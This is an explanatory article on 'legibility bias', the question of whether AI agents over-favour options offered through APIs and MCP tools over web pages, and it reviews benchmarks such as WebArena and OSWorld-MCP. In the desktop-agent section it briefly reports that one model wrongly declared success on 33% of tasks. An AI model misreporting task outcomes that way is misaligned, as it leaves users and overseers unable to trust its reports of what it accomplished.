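# Legibility bias: do AI agents favour options offered through structured interfaces?

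## What legibility bias is, and when preferring a structured interface is sensible

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching, comparing options, filling in forms, booking and buying. Some of the information it uses comes as structured data or through functions it can call, and the rest is on web pages, in images and on screens designed for people. An agent shows legibility bias when it chooses an option because it can easily read it or act on it, and gives that ease more weight than it is worth to the user.

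Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a quiet room in a small town for two nights in May. One hotel lists its rooms with a booking service that the agent can query, and a single request returns the available rooms, prices and cancellation terms. A better hotel nearby charges the same but takes bookings only through a form on its own site, which has a pop-up calendar and shows no price until the guest enters a name and phone number. The agent books the first hotel and never finds the better one. The traveller gets a decent room and a confirmation within a minute, and has no reason to suspect that the agent missed a better option.

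The agent may have chosen sensibly. Agents do fail at forms like that, and a traveller with no room is worse off than one in the second-best hotel. Preferring structured interfaces, which give an agent labelled data or callable functions, can be sensible. So can some reluctance to use messy interfaces, which are made for people, such as web pages, scanned documents and screens full of buttons. An agent shows legibility bias only if it favours structured interfaces more than the difference in cost and reliability warrants.

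### Where the word comes from

This sense of "legibility" comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott describes it as a central problem of statecraft. The premodern state knew very little about its subjects, their land, their harvests or even who they were. Officials therefore fitted complicated local customs of naming and landholding into a standard grid that a central office could record and monitor. Scott compares this to the redesign of the beehive. Honey cells in old straw hives had no standard arrangement, and harvesting usually meant driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. The modern hive keeps brood below and honey above, in vertical frames that the beekeeper can lift out and inspect.

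Scott returned to the idea in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Local names for people and places work well for locals who know them, while official names are meant to help a stranger find the right person or place in many localities. An agent is like that stranger, and may struggle with a hotel's awkward form that gives regular guests no trouble. The comparison is imperfect because Scott's officials could rearrange what they could not read, and an agent mostly skips it.

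The bias has no settled name in research, and related terms differ in meaning. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, a World Bank study of public services in 166 countries, distinguish "informational legibility", which is whether a chatbot can give specific guidance with an official source, from "agent operability", which is whether an agent can reach the service. Legibility scored higher than operability in every country, though the two scores rest on different tasks and rubrics. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, uses "agent legibility" for a quality of software code, describing how OpenAI's engineers arranged a whole project so that the company's coding agent, Codex, could reason about it. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) uses "machine readability" and "actionability" instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*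 (2026) applies "legible" to agents whose planning and tool choices people can understand. All of these terms describe how readable something is, whereas legibility bias concerns whether an agent passes over an option because another was easier to read.

### How an agent reads and acts

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of defined requests that a program can send to a service. In the hotel case, the agent sends a town, two dates and a number of guests, and the reply lists each room's details under fixed labels such as price and cancellation deadline. The agent doesn't have to search a page or find a button, but someone has to tell it which requests the service accepts, and each service has its own set.

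The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, deals with that last difficulty. A service runs an MCP server, and the agent's software requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, often a description in ordinary language, and a parameter schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts and how to arrange them. The model reads the entries, picks a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server returns the result as text, images or labelled data. Many failures are visible and easy to fix. For example, if the model writes a date in the wrong format, the server can return an error that describes the fault, and the model can correct the date and try again.

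Structured interfaces can still differ from site to site. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and gave agents several ways to access each. Every shop's MCP server had its own function names, parameter names and result format, so an agent comparing prices had to reconcile four result formats. NLWeb, a standard they also tested, removes much of this work because the agent asks a question in ordinary language and each shop returns data under a shared set of labels.

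The same shops also had ordinary web pages, where even a simple search meant opening the site, finding the search form, filling it in, submitting it and interpreting the resulting page. An agent can read such a page in different forms. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki home page as HTML (the code a browser uses to draw the page), as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot.

Raw HTML is complete but long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes up more than 100 lines. The same field takes a few lines in the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. *Snapshots*, a page in the documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, shows such an outline for a to-do list. Every heading, checkbox and link has its own line with a short reference code, so an agent can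 tick a box by naming its code, without working out where the box is on the screen.

The quality of the outline depends on how well the page is built. *Building Browser Agents* notes that many working websites fall short of the accessibility guidelines because their developers never put in the extra effort. *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a product that lets its Claude models operate a browser, lists content that often has no useful entry in the tree: interfaces drawn as a picture, embedded video, some very long lists, and elements inside frames from another site. If the hotel's pop-up calendar is one of these, an agent that reads only the tree has no calendar entry to click.

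Raw HTML might still contain the calendar, but whether that helps depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models made better use of the extra detail in HTML, and that within one model family the extra detail tended to hurt the performance of smaller models more. Legibility therefore depends on the agent as well as the page, so a hotel site that one agent uses easily can be difficult for another.

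The remaining option is for the agent to work from screenshots. It receives an image of the screen, picks a point by its pixel coordinates, clicks or types there, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a product that works this way, warns that dropdown menus and scrollbars can be tricky, and that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. The advantage of screenshots is that they are available everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents across desktop, mobile and web software, uses them by default because some applications may not expose clean structured data.

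A web page is still a messy interface when an agent reads it through the accessibility tree. The tree simplifies a page that was designed for people, and any information the page's developers left out is also missing from the tree.

### Options and routes

An option is what the agent chooses for the user, such as a particular hotel. A route is the channel the agent uses to reach that option, and one option may have several routes. For example, a hotel might take bookings for the same room at the same price through both an API and its website.

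*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from desktop software. A user wants a particular extension for a code editor. An agent needs at least four steps to install it through the editor's menus, but only one if it calls an MCP tool. The user gets the same extension either way, so it would be reasonable for the agent to always choose the tool.

Some products build this preference in. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's desktop agent, sets out a fixed order: Claude uses a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack) if one is available, otherwise a browser, and the screen only as a last resort. The stated reasons are speed and reliability. Fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen is slower and more error-prone. Both methods retrieve the same messages,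 so the user loses nothing when Claude tries the connector first.

An agent with the same order of routes might instead be asked to book a table for dinner on Friday, with a connector for one reservation service that half the restaurants in town use. If it tries the connector first and stops once it finds a table, it never considers the other half. The same order of routes was harmless when every route led to the same thing, but it isn't when some options lack the favoured route.

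Routes to the same option can also differ in the information they provide. A hotel's API might give the price but omit the photograph that shows a nightclub next door. An experiment that compares routes therefore has to establish that they lead to the same result and provide the same information.

### Where an option can lose

In the traveller's case, the better hotel was never in the agent's consideration set, the options that an agent looks at before it chooses, so the hotel's merits could not affect the choice. Lopopolo describes the same problem in a coding agent. Whatever Codex cannot reach while it is running "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including a design decision that the whole team settled in a chat thread. Whether the agent should have looked further depends on how much effort looking takes, which is a separate question from how to choose between two known hotels.

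An agent may also reject an option after examining it. For example, it may open both hotels' sites, see the price and location of each, and still choose the hotel it can query through a structured interface. This is the clearest place to look for a bias, since ignorance no longer explains the choice. But the choice doesn't prove bias, because the agent may have correctly judged that it would probably fail to complete the form on the other hotel's site.

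The agent may also choose the better hotel, fail to set the dates in the booking calendar, and book the hotel with the structured interface instead. The cause is a lack of skill rather than a preference. But if we count only final bookings, the result looks the same as if the agent had preferred that hotel from the start. The user can't tell the difference either. Jordan and colleagues observe that when something blocks an agent on a government site, the user learns only that the task was not completed.

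The distinction matters for fixing the problem as well as measuring it. Practice with pop-up calendars won't help an agent that never opens the hotel's site, nor will a wider search help one that opens the site but can't use the form.

### When the structured choice is the right one

A sensible agent takes the option with the highest value of

p · v − c

where v is what the option is worth to the user, p is the chance that the agent completes the task, and c is the cost of access, such as time and fees. All the amounts are in the same units, and a failed attempt is worth zero. The interface has no place of its own in the formula. It can matter only through p and c.

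Suppose the hotel with the structured interface is worth 80 to the traveller, and the agent has a 90% chance of booking it successfully. Subtracting 2 for access gives a score of 0.9 × 80 − 2 = 70. The better hotel is worth 100, but the deduction for getting through its form is 10. Its score depends on how good the agent is with such forms.

| Option | v | p | c | p · v − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
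| Structured hotel | 80 | 0.90 | 2 | 70 |
| Messy hotel, agent weak with forms | 100 | 0.70 | 10 | 60 |
| Messy hotel, break-even | 100 | 0.80 | 10 | 70 |
| Messy hotel, agent good with forms | 100 | 0.85 | 10 | 75 |

The agent is right to book the worse hotel at p = 0.7, but at p = 0.85 the same booking loses the traveller 5. Because the hotels and the decision are the same in both cases, you can't establish a bias from a record of agents picking structured options without also knowing p and c. Both can differ a great deal between interfaces. In the shops that Steiner and colleagues built, agents on ordinary pages were less accurate than agents using MCP or NLWeb and took about five times as long.

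The rule also gives the warranted premium, which is how much better a messy option must be to make up for its extra risk and the difficulty of access. To match a score of 70 after subtracting 10 for access, the messy hotel needs p · v = 80. At p = 0.7, that requires a value of about 114, which is 34 more than the structured hotel's, but the messy hotel offers only 20 more. At p = 0.85, a value of about 94 is enough, a premium of 14. An agent that required a premium of 30 at p = 0.85 would be asking for 16 too much. This excess is the size of its bias, and an experimenter could estimate it from many such choices.

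The right choice depends on the true p for this agent and this form. An agent that succeeds with 85% of such forms but acts as if it succeeded with 70% will make a choice that looks reasonable by its own estimate but leaves the traveller 5 worse off. Fixed rules can lead to the same mistake. Telling an agent to prefer structured channels is good advice when p is 0.7, but it becomes bad advice if a better model raises p to 0.85 and nobody updates the instruction.

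Giving failure a value of zero treats the choice as a single attempt, but an agent that fails to book one hotel can often try the other. If failures are obvious and both rooms stay available, then even at p = 0.7, trying the form first scores 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 81, while trying the structured hotel first scores 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 76. The form is now the better first choice because, if it fails, the traveller loses only the effort.

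Correcting the other simplification counts against the messy hotel, because some failures are worse than no booking. An agent that doesn't check which dates the calendar has selected, for example, might book a non-refundable room for the wrong ones. If every failure costs the traveller a further amount L, each hotel's score falls by (1 − p) · L. At p = 0.85, the messy hotel's lead of 5 shrinks by 0.05 for each unit of L and disappears when L reaches 100.

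## Web tasks done through pages and through APIs

How strongly an agent should prefer structured interfaces depends on the chance of success, p, and the cost of access, c, in the rule p · v − c. Several experiments estimate both by giving agents the same tasks through web pages and through structured interfaces. The estimates vary widely. In some comparisons the structured interface doubles an agent's success rate, and in others the web page does better.

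### Browsing and API calls on WebArena

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of web tasks done through pages and through APIs. It used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working replicas of websites. The sites are a GitLab server for software projects, a map, an online shop, the shop's back office and a Reddit-style forum. A few tasks span two sites.

Three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o. The browsing agent read each page through its accessibility tree, then clicked and typed. The API agent wrote short programs that sent requests to the sites, and never opened a page. The hybrid agent could do either at every step. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%.

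One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a software project on GitLab. The browsing agent logged in, found the project's history and scrolled through other people's changes until it ran out of steps, then answered that the user had made none. The API agent used three lines of code to request the list of changes and count those with the user's name.

The structured interface raised c as well as p. The API agent cost about $1.20 a task and the browsing agent about $0.10, mainly because the API agent's prompt had to describe the available requests, and GitLab alone had 988.

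The hybrid agent could choose its own channels, and it usually used both:

| Channels the hybrid used | Share of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing and API | 77.7% | 42.0% |
| API only | 8.0% | 40.0% |
| Browsing only | 14.3% | 25.0% |

These figures can't show a bias. The hybrid chose its channels separately for each task, so each row covers different tasks, on sites with APIs of different quality. In the appendix, whose totals differ slightly, 72 of the 98 browsing-only tasks were in the online shop, where the API lacked some functions, such as adding an item to a wish list. Of the 64 API-only tasks, 38 were on GitLab, which had extensive and well-documented APIs. In the shop, browsing alone succeeded on 17 of 72 tasks (24%) and the API alone on 3 of 14 (21%). On GitLab, browsing alone succeeded on 1 of 14 and the API alone on 18 of 38. Even these comparisons within a site are unreliable,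 since the hybrid may have used the API alone only on tasks that suited the API.

Even perfectly matched tasks wouldn't settle whether agents favour options offered through APIs. WebArena specifies what counts as success for each task, and web pages and APIs are only different ways to achieve it. The hybrid agent never had to choose between a better item on a web page and a worse one available through an API.

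Song and colleagues describe one clear mistake in which the hybrid agent underused the structured interface. The task was to find the email address of the person who had made the most changes to a project. The API agent found it with a single request. The hybrid agent had the same API but only browsed, and it ran out of steps.

An API also helps only with the functions it covers. Song and colleagues found that APIs alone could not solve half of a random sample of 100 tasks. The API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9% after they added 13 kinds of request, including one for voting on posts, to the original 18.

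### What has changed since 2024

Browser agents have improved a lot. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) reports that IBM's CUGA, a leading browser agent, averages 61.7% on WebArena, about four times the score of the GPT-4o browsing agent. CUGA scores only 35.4% on tasks that span several sites, which suggests that browser agents may struggle with comparison shopping.

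APIs still help newer models. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran the hybrid agent with five of them. GPT-5 scored 36.5% by browsing and 49.9% with the APIs, and the other four gained between 12 and 20 percentage points. But GPT-5 gained slightly more from a change in how it browsed. It scored 52.9% without tools on almost the same tasks in WALT, a framework that shows the model screenshots as well as the page's code.

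Lou and colleagues also sorted tasks by how many tools the agent had used, where a tool could be an API request or a ready-made sequence of browser actions. The hybrid succeeded on 39.0% of the tasks it did without tools, 50.3% of those with one tool and 41.2% of those with more. In WALT, the success rate fell from 56.3% without tools to 43.6% with one and 32.1% with more. This fall is more likely to have come from agents using plain browsing for the easier tasks and tools for the harder ones than from the tools doing great harm, since making them available lowered GPT-5's overall success by only 2 points. The same kind of selection could have affected the 2024 figures.

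GPT-5 mini explored the sites and turned what it found into WALT's tools. Model-written tools like these gave consistent gains only to models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. The hybrid's human-written APIs helped every model.

A structured interface can also be much worse than a web page. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested four models on 729 tasks across three business platforms, one of them ServiceNow's own (*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, 2026). Agents using publicly available MCP servers completed 33% to 39% of the tasks. Agents using a browser completed 69% to 80%, and agents that wrote their own API requests from a terminal completed 73% to 79%. For most models, the best results came from writing API requests and the worst from MCP servers, although both are structured interfaces.

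The MCP servers did badly because they lacked the right tools. ServiceNow's server had 83 narrow tools, and agents using it completed 12% to 19% of the tasks on that platform. The server for ERPNext, a system for running a company's accounts and stock, had seven tools that could read or change any kind of record. Agents using it completed 56% to 69% of the tasks. An agent that always preferred MCP to the browser would have lost about half of its successes.

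The browser and terminal agents differed mainly in cost. Their overall success rates were within about a point of each other for three of the four models, but the browser agents cost two to eight times as much per task. An agent therefore has good reason to choose the terminal when both routes lead to the same result, but almost no reason to accept a worse result just to use it.

Bechard and colleagues also built a hybrid agent with both a browser and a terminal, and told it to prefer the terminal for data operations. On the ServiceNow tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% of its calls still went to the browser, so any bias here was towards the less structured interface. To filter a list of records, the hybrid made 30 to 50 browser calls and often hit its limit, while the terminal agent needed only a few requests. The hybrid cost $3.02 a task, against $0.78 for the terminal agent, and completed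 slightly fewer tasks.

The browser was still the right choice for some tasks. One required an administrator to act temporarily as another user. The terminal agent sent what looked like the correct request and the server returned a success code, but nothing had changed, because the feature depended on the browser's login session. The success code made this failure harder to spot than many API errors. The terminal agent failed every task of this kind, while the browser agent needed two clicks.

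### Four shops, four interfaces

Steiner and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an agent choosing between sellers. They stocked their four simulated shops with 4,421 real product offers collected from the web, and set 91 tasks that involved finding products, comparing prices across shops and buying. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as well as ordinary web pages (HTML), MCP and NLWeb. In the RAG setup, a search engine had already collected the pages of all four shops and stripped out menus and code. The agent searched this single index instead of visiting the shops, and could call functions to fill a cart and pay.

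The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. If five offers match a request and the agent returns four offers, three of them correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The completion rate is the share of tasks for which the whole answer is exactly right.

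| Interface | F1 | Completion rate | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 0.57 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 0.68 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 0.62 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.64 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine the cost. The HTML agent used so many because it averaged 23 steps per task and kept having to read new page outlines. The MCP and NLWeb agents typically made four to six searches.

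The gap in F1 depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Find products from a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill a cart or check out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

When the user names an exact product, the structured interfaces do much better than the HTML agent. When the request is vague, such as one for a compact keyboard for working remotely with a laptop, the HTML agent does better than both RAG and MCP. It also does slightly better than NLWeb at finding the cheapest product. These margins are small, and there are only 19 vague tasks and 26 cheapest-product tasks, but neither set shows the large disadvantage for web pages that the overall averages suggest.

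With GPT-5, the strongest model overall, pages look even better. On vague requests, the HTML agent scored 0.78, compared with 0.65 for MCP and 0.72 for NLWeb, though RAG scored 0.82. The HTML agent was slow, taking 641 seconds per task compared with 119 for MCP. Pages do worse on vague requests on average, but an agent running on GPT-5 would be wrong to avoid them for that reason if the user could wait more than ten minutes.

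Structured data didn't prevent errors of judgement either. Steiner and colleagues checked the mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made through the three other interfaces. With MCP, GPT-4.1 included 199 wrong products and missed 45 right ones. Many of the wrong products were close to what the user wanted, such as a kit of memory modules instead of a single module of the same capacity. The agents also sometimes read "more than" as "equal to".

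The format of the data may not be the only cause of the gaps, because the interfaces also had different search engines. The HTML agent used each shop's ordinary search box. The other three used a system that compares the meaning of a query with that of each product's text, so it can find a suitable item even if the description uses different words. The agents differed too. The HTML agent came from an earlier benchmark, while the others had a built-in routine for judging their search results and trying again.

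The RAG agent had the best overall F1, even though its index held text from the same web pages that the HTML agent browsed. Its lead must therefore come from better search, shorter text, the cart functions or the agent's design, not from labelled product data supplied by the shops. A shop with good pages and a good search engine might close much of the gap without offering an API.

### How much preference this justifies

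F1 gives partial credit, so the completion rate is a better guide to p, the probability of success. The cart and checkout tasks are the closest to booking a hotel, and there were 15 of them, so the published rates convert easily into counts. If we ignore c for now, the ratio of the two success rates tells us how many times as much an option on a web page must be worth to justify choosing it over one offered through MCP. With 14 successes through MCP and 10 through pages, for example, the page option must be worth 1.4 times as much, a warranted premium of 40%.

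| Model | Completed through pages | Completed through MCP | Warranted premium for pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | −27% |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 8% |
| All four | 46 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 7% |

On average, a product sold through a web page needed to be only 7% better than one sold through MCP to be the right choice. For GPT-4.1 this premium is negative, so the agent should have preferred the page even for a somewhat worse product. These numbers are rough, because a single extra success through pages would cut GPT-5's premium from 40% to 27%, and the calculation assumes that every failure is equally bad for the user. Still, the premiums differ enough between agents that one general rule about structured interfaces would serve some of them badly.

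Adding c changes little for an expensive purchase. Across all tasks, using pages cost 25 cents more than using MCP and took nearly four minutes longer. For a $200 hotel room, 25 cents is about an eighth of 1% of the price. The extra cost matters more for cheap items, and the delay matters more to someone waiting at the screen or to an agent that has to check dozens of sellers.

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) estimates the time difference on real websites. Many sites' pages load their content through internal APIs. Unbrowse, a product from the lead author's company, records requests to these APIs so that agents can repeat them directly. Across 94 sites, direct requests took an average of 0.95 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for browser automation. The direct requests had an advantage because Unbrowse had already learned the routes, and the test covered only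 looking up information.

The paper also gives a condition for when an agent should pay for a recorded route. The fee must be less than the expected cost of finding the route in a browser:

fee < delay + computing + tokens + (chance of failure × cost of retrying)

This is a sensible way to choose between two routes to the same hotel. But it doesn't include v, so an agent that used it to choose between two hotels would ignore how good they were and pick whichever was easier to reach.

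### Making the same website easier to read

All these comparisons change both the interface and the agent's whole way of working. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* kept the agent in a browser and changed the website. It compared two versions of a simulated shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. In the ordinary version, the product data was buried in the page's scripts. The "agent-ready" version also provided it as labelled data, gave buttons and other controls explicit names, and added dates showing how current the information was and evidence for product claims.

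Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions, for 300 runs in all. Two people graded each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The agents passed 134 of 150 runs (89.3%) on the agent-ready version and 74 of 150 (49.3%) on the ordinary one. They also took fewer steps on the agent-ready version, averaging 6.5 compared with 9.3.

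Most of the difference came from incomplete answers. On the ordinary site, agents often reached the right product or page but left out some of the details. Graders marked 43 runs there as partial successes, compared with three on the agent-ready site. Counting partial successes, the success rate was 91.3% on the agent-ready site and 78% on the ordinary one. To make up for the lower chance of success, an option on the ordinary site must be worth 81% more if the user needs a complete answer, but only 17% more if a partial success is good enough.

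The gains were also concentrated in a few tasks. Pass rates rose from 23% to 100% and from 17% to 93% on two tasks that called for detailed information and comparisons. On two of the other three, choosing a product under several constraints and looking up a shop policy, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Easier reading seems to have helped the agent more when it had to gather many facts than when it had to weigh them.

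Another reason for caution about the headline figure is that the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so ten runs of the same task may amount to much less than ten independent tests. They also made all the changes together, so it's impossible to tell which ones worked. Some of the changes added information as well as making existing information easier to read, so any improvement may be partly due to the extra information.

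The agents never had to choose between the two versions, but the experiment shows that p can change a great deal without an API. A hotel that labels its calendar properly and puts its prices in the page might remove much of an agent's justified reluctance to use its site.

### Pictures remain a weak point

The newest models in these web experiments date from early 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a more recent measure of what models still get wrong. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, models had to count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture had no steam rising from them, and name the colours of particular letters in a neon sign.

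The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. This would over-represent whatever models find hard, so the 73% isn't a general error rate for images. The questions also had to be answerable in one reply, without tools, so the exam doesn't measure how often an agent can complete a booking form.

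Its results on consistency are still relevant because using a web page takes many steps. Suppose each step has a 98% chance of success and the agent can't recover from mistakes. It would complete 63% of tasks that take 23 steps, the average for the HTML agent in the four shops, but 89% of tasks that take six. If the chance per step rose to 99.5%, it would complete 89% of the 23-step tasks and 97% of the six-step tasks. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so the true gap should be smaller. Even so, small gains in reliability can greatly reduce how strongly an agent should prefer a shorter structured route.

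Better vision may matter less for many pages, because agents can read most of the content as text. Steiner and colleagues turned screenshots off for their HTML agent because earlier tests in the same shops had shown that adding them made it perform worse. Lou and colleagues found that screenshots helped GPT-5 in WALT, but it still completed 46.2% of tasks in the shop's back office without them, compared with 52.2% with them. An agent with poor vision has good reason to be wary of judging a hotel room from its photographs, but much less reason to avoid a hotel whose page gives the price, dates and cancellation terms in text.

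## Desktop agents that leave their tools unused

Desktop agents can often choose at each step between clicking through an application's menus and calling a tool that does the same job directly, so a general preference for structured interfaces should show up in these choices. Some agents do rely heavily on the tools, but others hardly use them, even when a tool would save many steps.

Each task in these tests specifies the result, such as a spreadsheet with a new column, so agents choose how to produce it, not which option to pick. The tests therefore can't establish or rule out legibility bias, but they can show whether agents have habits that might lead to it.

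### 158 tools beside the mouse and keyboard

Jia and colleagues published the OSWorld-MCP benchmark in October 2025. It uses 361 tasks from OSWorld, an older test of how well agents operate real desktop software such as LibreOffice and the VLC media player. OSWorld gave agents 11 basic actions, including clicking, typing and scrolling, and Jia and colleagues added 158 MCP tools covering seven applications. At each step, the agent saw a screenshot, then either took a basic action or called a tool.

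OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to solve the OSWorld tasks, and 72 of its working solutions became tools. Another 192 tools came from existing MCP servers. Reviewers removed duplicates and tools that were too specific to one task. They also found that at least one tool would make 250 of the tasks much more efficient, but that no tool would do this for 111 others.

Having the tools helped almost every model. With a 15-step limit, o3's accuracy rose from 8.3% to 20.4%, and nearly all of the gain came from tasks where a tool would help. With a 50-step limit, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 43.3%, and its average step count fell from 24.7 to 20.1. The abstract of Jia and colleagues' conference version gives somewhat different figures (17.6% for o3 with tools, and a rise from 38.9% to 45.0% for Claude), but the direction is the same.

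Showing an agent more tools can evidently make it less accurate and less likely to use them. A search system normally showed the agent only the tools for the application it was using. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tool descriptions at once, its accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. On tasks where tools would help, the share of its successes that used them fell from 82% to 69%.

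### What the tool invocation rate counts

The most quoted number from OSWorld-MCP is a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3% for the best model. This sounds as if the model called a tool in about a third of the tasks, but the formula measures something else:

TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

N_t is the number of tasks where a tool would help (250), and n_t is the number of those that the agent completed with at least one tool call. N_g is the number of tasks where no tool would help (111), and n_g is the number of those that the agent completed without any tool calls.

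Failed tasks add nothing to the numerator, whether or not the agent called a tool, so the rate can't exceed accuracy. The numerator also includes successful tasks in which the agent called no tools.

The 36.3% comes from Claude Sonnet 4 with a limit of 50 steps, and its accuracy in the same runs was 43.3%. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Tasks | Total | Completed | Counted in the rate |
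|---|---|---|---|
| A tool would help | 250 | 106 | 88, with a tool |
| No tool would help | 111 | 50 | 43, without a tool |
| All | 361 | 156 | 131 (36.3%) |

When Claude succeeded at a task where a tool would help, it had used one about 83% of the time, which isn't much reluctance. About a third of the tasks counted in the 36.3% involved no tool call.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) later misread the figure in *Screenshots or Tools?*, citing it as the share of tasks on which even strong models use tools. Jia and colleagues treat it as a sign that models call tools too rarely, and report that models with higher rates also tend to be more accurate. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a task counts towards the rate only if the model completes it.

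It is more informative to divide the rate by accuracy within each group of tasks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, give the necessary figures for several newer models, on the 333 tasks that have a solution:

| Model | Accuracy | TIR | Successes with a tool, where one would help | Successes without a tool, where none would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 40.2% | 84% | 81% |
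| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 48.1% | 41.1% | 81% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 34.2% | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.8% | 11.7% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.2% | 8.4% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B completed almost the same share of tasks, but in their successes on tasks where a tool would help, Gemini used one 84% of the time and Qwen 2%. The small Qwen3-VL-8B model had a tool invocation rate of 8.4% even though it used no tools in the tasks it completed. GUI-Owl, a model built to operate screens, came closest to using tools only where they help.

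These shares leave out failures, where an agent may behave differently. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 made more tool calls when it failed. On tasks where tools would help, it averaged 4.3 calls per success and 5.4 per failure. On tasks where the reviewers thought no tool would help, it averaged 2.9 and 3.8. If this model chooses its route badly, it is more likely to overuse tools than to neglect them.

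### The same tools help one model and hurt another

Fan and colleagues studied tool neglect more closely by comparing two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks. The "Thinking" version, unlike the "Instruct" version, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Everything else was the same, including the 120 tools and the search system that showed each agent the 18 most relevant ones.

Adding the tools raised the reasoning model's accuracy from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the other model's from 25.4% to 19.5%. These figures are averages over five runs, and chance variation between runs would not easily explain either change.

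The model without reasoning never used the spreadsheet tools and sometimes tried to call tools that didn't exist. It wrongly declared success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model. Fan and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning caused the difference, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

Tool calls probably explain only part of either change. The results for individual applications imply that about 45% of the reasoning model's extra successes came in four applications where it never called a tool. About half of the other model's losses came in the same four, where it also called none. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. Listing tools in the prompt may therefore change how an agent clicks and types, even if it never calls them.

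The reasoning model called a tool on only 55 of the 309 tasks, or 23.9% of the 230 tasks where a tool could help. In VLC, a tool applied to 16 of 17 tasks, but the model never used one. Fan and colleagues call this shortfall the adoption gap.

Leaving a tool unused can be the right choice. The reasoning model used tools most often in the word processor (on 52% of tasks) and the slide editor (40%), and these were the two applications where having tools lowered its accuracy. If an agent often gives a tool the wrong inputs, it may be more likely to succeed with the mouse until it learns to use the tool.

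### A bonus for calling tools

Fan and colleagues then tried to close the gap with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The reasoning model made eight attempts at each task. Each step of an attempt received a training signal, A, which determined how strongly to encourage or discourage what the model had done there:

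A = (1/T) · (R − μ)/σ + 0.1 · b

R is the reward for the whole attempt: +1 for success or −1 for failure, minus small penalties for taking many steps. Subtracting μ, the average reward over the eight attempts, and dividing by σ, the spread of those rewards, measures how good this attempt was compared with the others. T is the number of steps. The last term is the bonus for using tools. In it, b is 1 if the step made a new tool call that ran without error and wasn't just a request to read something, and 0 otherwise.

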